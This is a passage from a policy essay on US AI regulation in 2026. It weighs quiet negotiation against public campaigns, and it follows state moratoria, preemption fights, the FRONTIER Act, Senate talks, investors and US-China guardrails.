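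Leicht therefore wants companies and safety advocates to settle such rules among specialists. Both fund politicians and could use that influence to keep the subject out of campaigns for a while. On issues that will attract public attention anyway, such as jobs, they should have workable proposals ready, as Senator Kefauver did before the thalidomide scandal. For instance, they might persuade politicians who want to tax tokens (the small units of text that AI systems process) to raise corporate income tax instead.

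A letter written after the midterms partly supports Leicht's argument. On 19 November John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. In the letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), he connects AI to entry-level jobs, energy bills, farmers' water, inequality, war and terrorism, and presents action on it as a way for Democrats to win voters' trust before the next presidential election. But he also asks Democrats to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems without people directing the work. Such a ban would be a form of restraint aimed at loss of control. Public attention had not led Hickenlooper to drop that concern, though a request to consider a ban is much less specific than a definition that a court could apply.

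### Three replies to Leicht

One reply is that the companies will block any deal that campaigners seek quietly. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, blames lobbying by large technology companies, along with reluctant governments and American trade pressure, for turning the EU's AI Act into a diluted compromise. Leicht concedes that campaigners are rational to raise the alarm if the industry seems opposed to all regulation, and warns companies that a few more months without rules could lead to much harsher rules later.

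In 2023 Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held nine closed-door forums on AI. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) write in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that technology executives got extraordinary access to senators, and that the final report emphasised funding for AI and contained little about limits. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk systems and personal data all failed. Hickok and Rotenberg think secrecy contributed, because neither the press nor the public understood what senators were proposing. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning the negotiations, and this one case isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

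California had more success. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required independent audits and made developers of large models liable for harm. He then asked a group of experts for alternatives, and their work led to a milder law on transparency and whistleblowers, which Anthropic endorsed and other large companies opposed. This is close to the kind of compromise Leicht recommends, which specialists work out after a public fight has shown companies what they might face. It also fits Culpepper's theory, since the quieter process produced the weaker rules.

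Hickok and Rotenberg also object on democratic grounds that Congress should work in the open and hear from people harmed by badly designed systems. They note that even the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 held public hearings. Leicht, who admits to being troubled by this, answers that elected representatives may try to find a solution first and let voters judge it afterwards. But voters can hardly judge a record that donors have persuaded candidates not to discuss. Growing dependence on AI could also make restraint more expensive in the meantime.

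The last reply is that a crude limit may be better than none. In *Time* magazine in 2023, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, called for a worldwide halt to large training runs and a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a system. Because computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a system is, such a ceiling would stop some harmless projects. Someone with Yudkowsky's beliefs would consider that a minor loss, and Leicht acknowledges that people who think doom is very likely will accept unreliable progress.

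Suppose, to use invented numbers, that quiet talks have a 10 per cent chance of producing a precise rule that halves the risk from AI. On average, they reduce the risk by 5 per cent. A public campaign has a 40 per cent chance of producing a law, but that law is equally likely to reduce the risk by 25 per cent or increase it by 10 per cent. On average, the campaign reduces the risk by 3 per cent, so the quiet talks are better. If resistance from companies cut the talks' chance of success to below 6 per cent, the campaign would be better. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is therefore about how willing companies are to accept a binding rule when few people are watching.

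### Blocking a law and writing one

Public attention has been most effective at stopping things. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. According to Tran, Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, helped rally opposition by calling the ban a giveaway to Silicon Valley. Leicht recalls that opponents ranged from artists in Nashville to people who fear AI could cause human extinction. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

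By November 2025, Republicans were looking for another way to bar states from enforcing AI laws, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). In December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override these laws since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

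The members of this coalition only had to agree that they disliked the bar. A songwriter could oppose it to protect a state law against AI imitations of singers' voices, a conservative to defend states' powers, and a safety researcher to let California regulate advanced models. It is also usually easier to block a bill in Congress than to pass one. To pass a law, the members would have to overcome opponents trying to block it and decide what it should contain. Tran notes that Hawley has proposed audits of algorithms and copyright protection for artists, while Sanders has proposed a tax on robots to support displaced workers. Neither senator's supporters would get what they wanted from the other's bill, and a researcher who fears losing control of AI might get little from either.

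The main federal safety bill has already divided the coalition. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating AI model development, and that groups representing industry, labour and civil society all opposed it. States could still have regulated how people use AI, but ArcaMax reports that the draft would have replaced laws on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

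The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced part of it in July as the FRONTIER Act. According to Capitol Releases, they narrowed the override of state laws and sharpened the sections on audits and reporting, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, endorsed the new bill. This counts somewhat against Leicht's argument, since outside criticism made the bill more precise. Another group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was only partly satisfied. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it objects that the bill still overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

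In September both groups signed a letter to the Senate's leaders, which ARI (2026) published. Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute (which campaigns on extreme risks) and the conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed. The letter describes the risks of the most advanced systems as catastrophic and plausibly existential, but its signatories asked for safety regulation rather than a halt. They wanted binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress.

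### What has become of the main proposals

New York has the strictest statewide limit. Its legislature passed a one-year moratorium on large data centres in June 2026, but Governor Kathy Hochul acted on her own instead (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). Her executive order of 14 July stops construction for up to a year while the state writes rules to protect the environment and the power grid (ABC11, 2026, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*). Hochul said she was concerned about utility bills, water and noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). Companies can address all of these concerns by building better data centres or building in another state, and New Yorkers can keep using AI as before.

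Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium, but City Journal notes that the governor vetoed it. Local voters there approved their own temporary halts in November.

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed stopping data centre construction nationwide until strong regulations are in place. Unlike a state moratorium, this would slow the growth of the computing power that companies use to train more capable systems. But companies could still train such systems in the data centres they already have. Leicht calls the plan an ineffective version of an ill-advised idea and gives it practically no chance of passing.

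The FRONTIER Act has better prospects, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action after the House sent it to two committees on 23 July. The largest developers would have to publish safety plans, register with a new official in the Commerce Department and pay for an independent audit every year. According to a summary from Representative Trahan's office (2026), developers would also have to report serious safety incidents and publish an account of each new frontier model's capabilities and risks by the time they deployed it. A company that met these requirements could keep training more capable systems.

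Senators considered something stronger. A September draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On 10 September senators hoped to introduce a bipartisan safety bill within days (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By 29 September the bipartisan talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican leading them with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, said the parties still had no agreement (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

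| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| New York moratorium | Can run until July 2027 | Location of data centres |
| Maine moratorium | Vetoed | Location of data centres |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | Not passed | Data centre construction, and so capability indirectly |
| FRONTIER Act | Not passed | None of capability, location or use; sets duties for developers |
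| Senate safety draft | Stalled | Release of unsafe models, and so their use |

The only one of these measures to take effect limits where companies can build. None directly limits how capable an AI system may become, though a government that could block a model's release would give companies less reason to train it. Any federal bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

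### The next Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January, and AI has become an issue in their Senate leadership contest. Chris Van Hollen's plan includes compulsory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers and a bipartisan joint committee (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, published a separate framework in October that relies on federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

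Democrats will still need Republican help. Hickenlooper expects them to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Trump could then veto the bill. McGuire notes that the White House's March 2026 framework focused on overriding state laws while supporting a few federal measures such as child safety. The most likely bargain is therefore federal safety rules in exchange for weaker state powers, the trade that divided the coalition over the FRONTIER Act.

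Committees can investigate without the president's signature. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks lawmakers' plans to examine AI companies, chipmakers and data centres. Hearings would not themselves limit AI, but they could keep it in the news and put companies' records in front of the public before the next serious accident.

### Investors and China

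*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says that technology shares lost about $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms. The election explains only part of the fall. Reuters reported that investors feared a Democratic Congress would slow data centre construction, but also worried about how AI companies were financing themselves and whether the spending would pay off.

Falls in AI share prices give lawmakers a reason to avoid restraint. Voters have no particular reason to blame Congress if AI shares crash because investors lose faith in the technology, but if Congress had just halted the training of new systems, the companies would blame the whole crash on the halt. A senator who wants to act on AI but fears that blame will prefer audits, which investors may hardly notice.

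Two leading Democrats, Hickenlooper and Van Hollen, still called for safety regulation within three weeks of the November fall, and Van Hollen also called for closer oversight of the AI sector's finances. But neither proposed to stop companies from building data centres, and neither has yet had to vote on a measure that investors expected to be costly. A longer slump might eventually make restraint easier, because a limit would do less harm to an economy that had already lost its AI boom.

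Competition with China is also a stronger argument against limits on capability than against other rules. A halt to training could lose the United States its lead, whereas an annual audit only takes an American company some time and money. Hickenlooper raises the possibility of banning recursive self-improvement but doesn't say what the United States should do if China continues to pursue it.

McGuire, a specialist in China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Washington has drawn the wrong conclusion from this rivalry, because resisting all regulation lets public anger build until Congress responds to a crisis with a hasty law. Such a law might fail to protect Americans and also damage their industry. McGuire would instead use export controls to keep chips and other technology from China. A longer lead would give the United States time to test its systems before release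 and to share the gains more widely. McGuire supports safety regulation but rejects a "draconian pause" as politically unsustainable. The plan depends on the controls working and on the tests taking less time than the lead provides.

An agreement with China would weaken the case against restraint, because each country could slow down without falling behind the other. After meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China said that AI should always remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements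 released after the talks.

That promise covers only how armed forces use AI, so companies could still train more capable systems even if both countries kept it. A limit on training would also require each government to check what was happening in the other's data centres. Leicht thinks such a treaty needs patient negotiation away from public pressure. Until one exists, a senator who proposes to limit training cannot point to a Chinese commitment to do the same.
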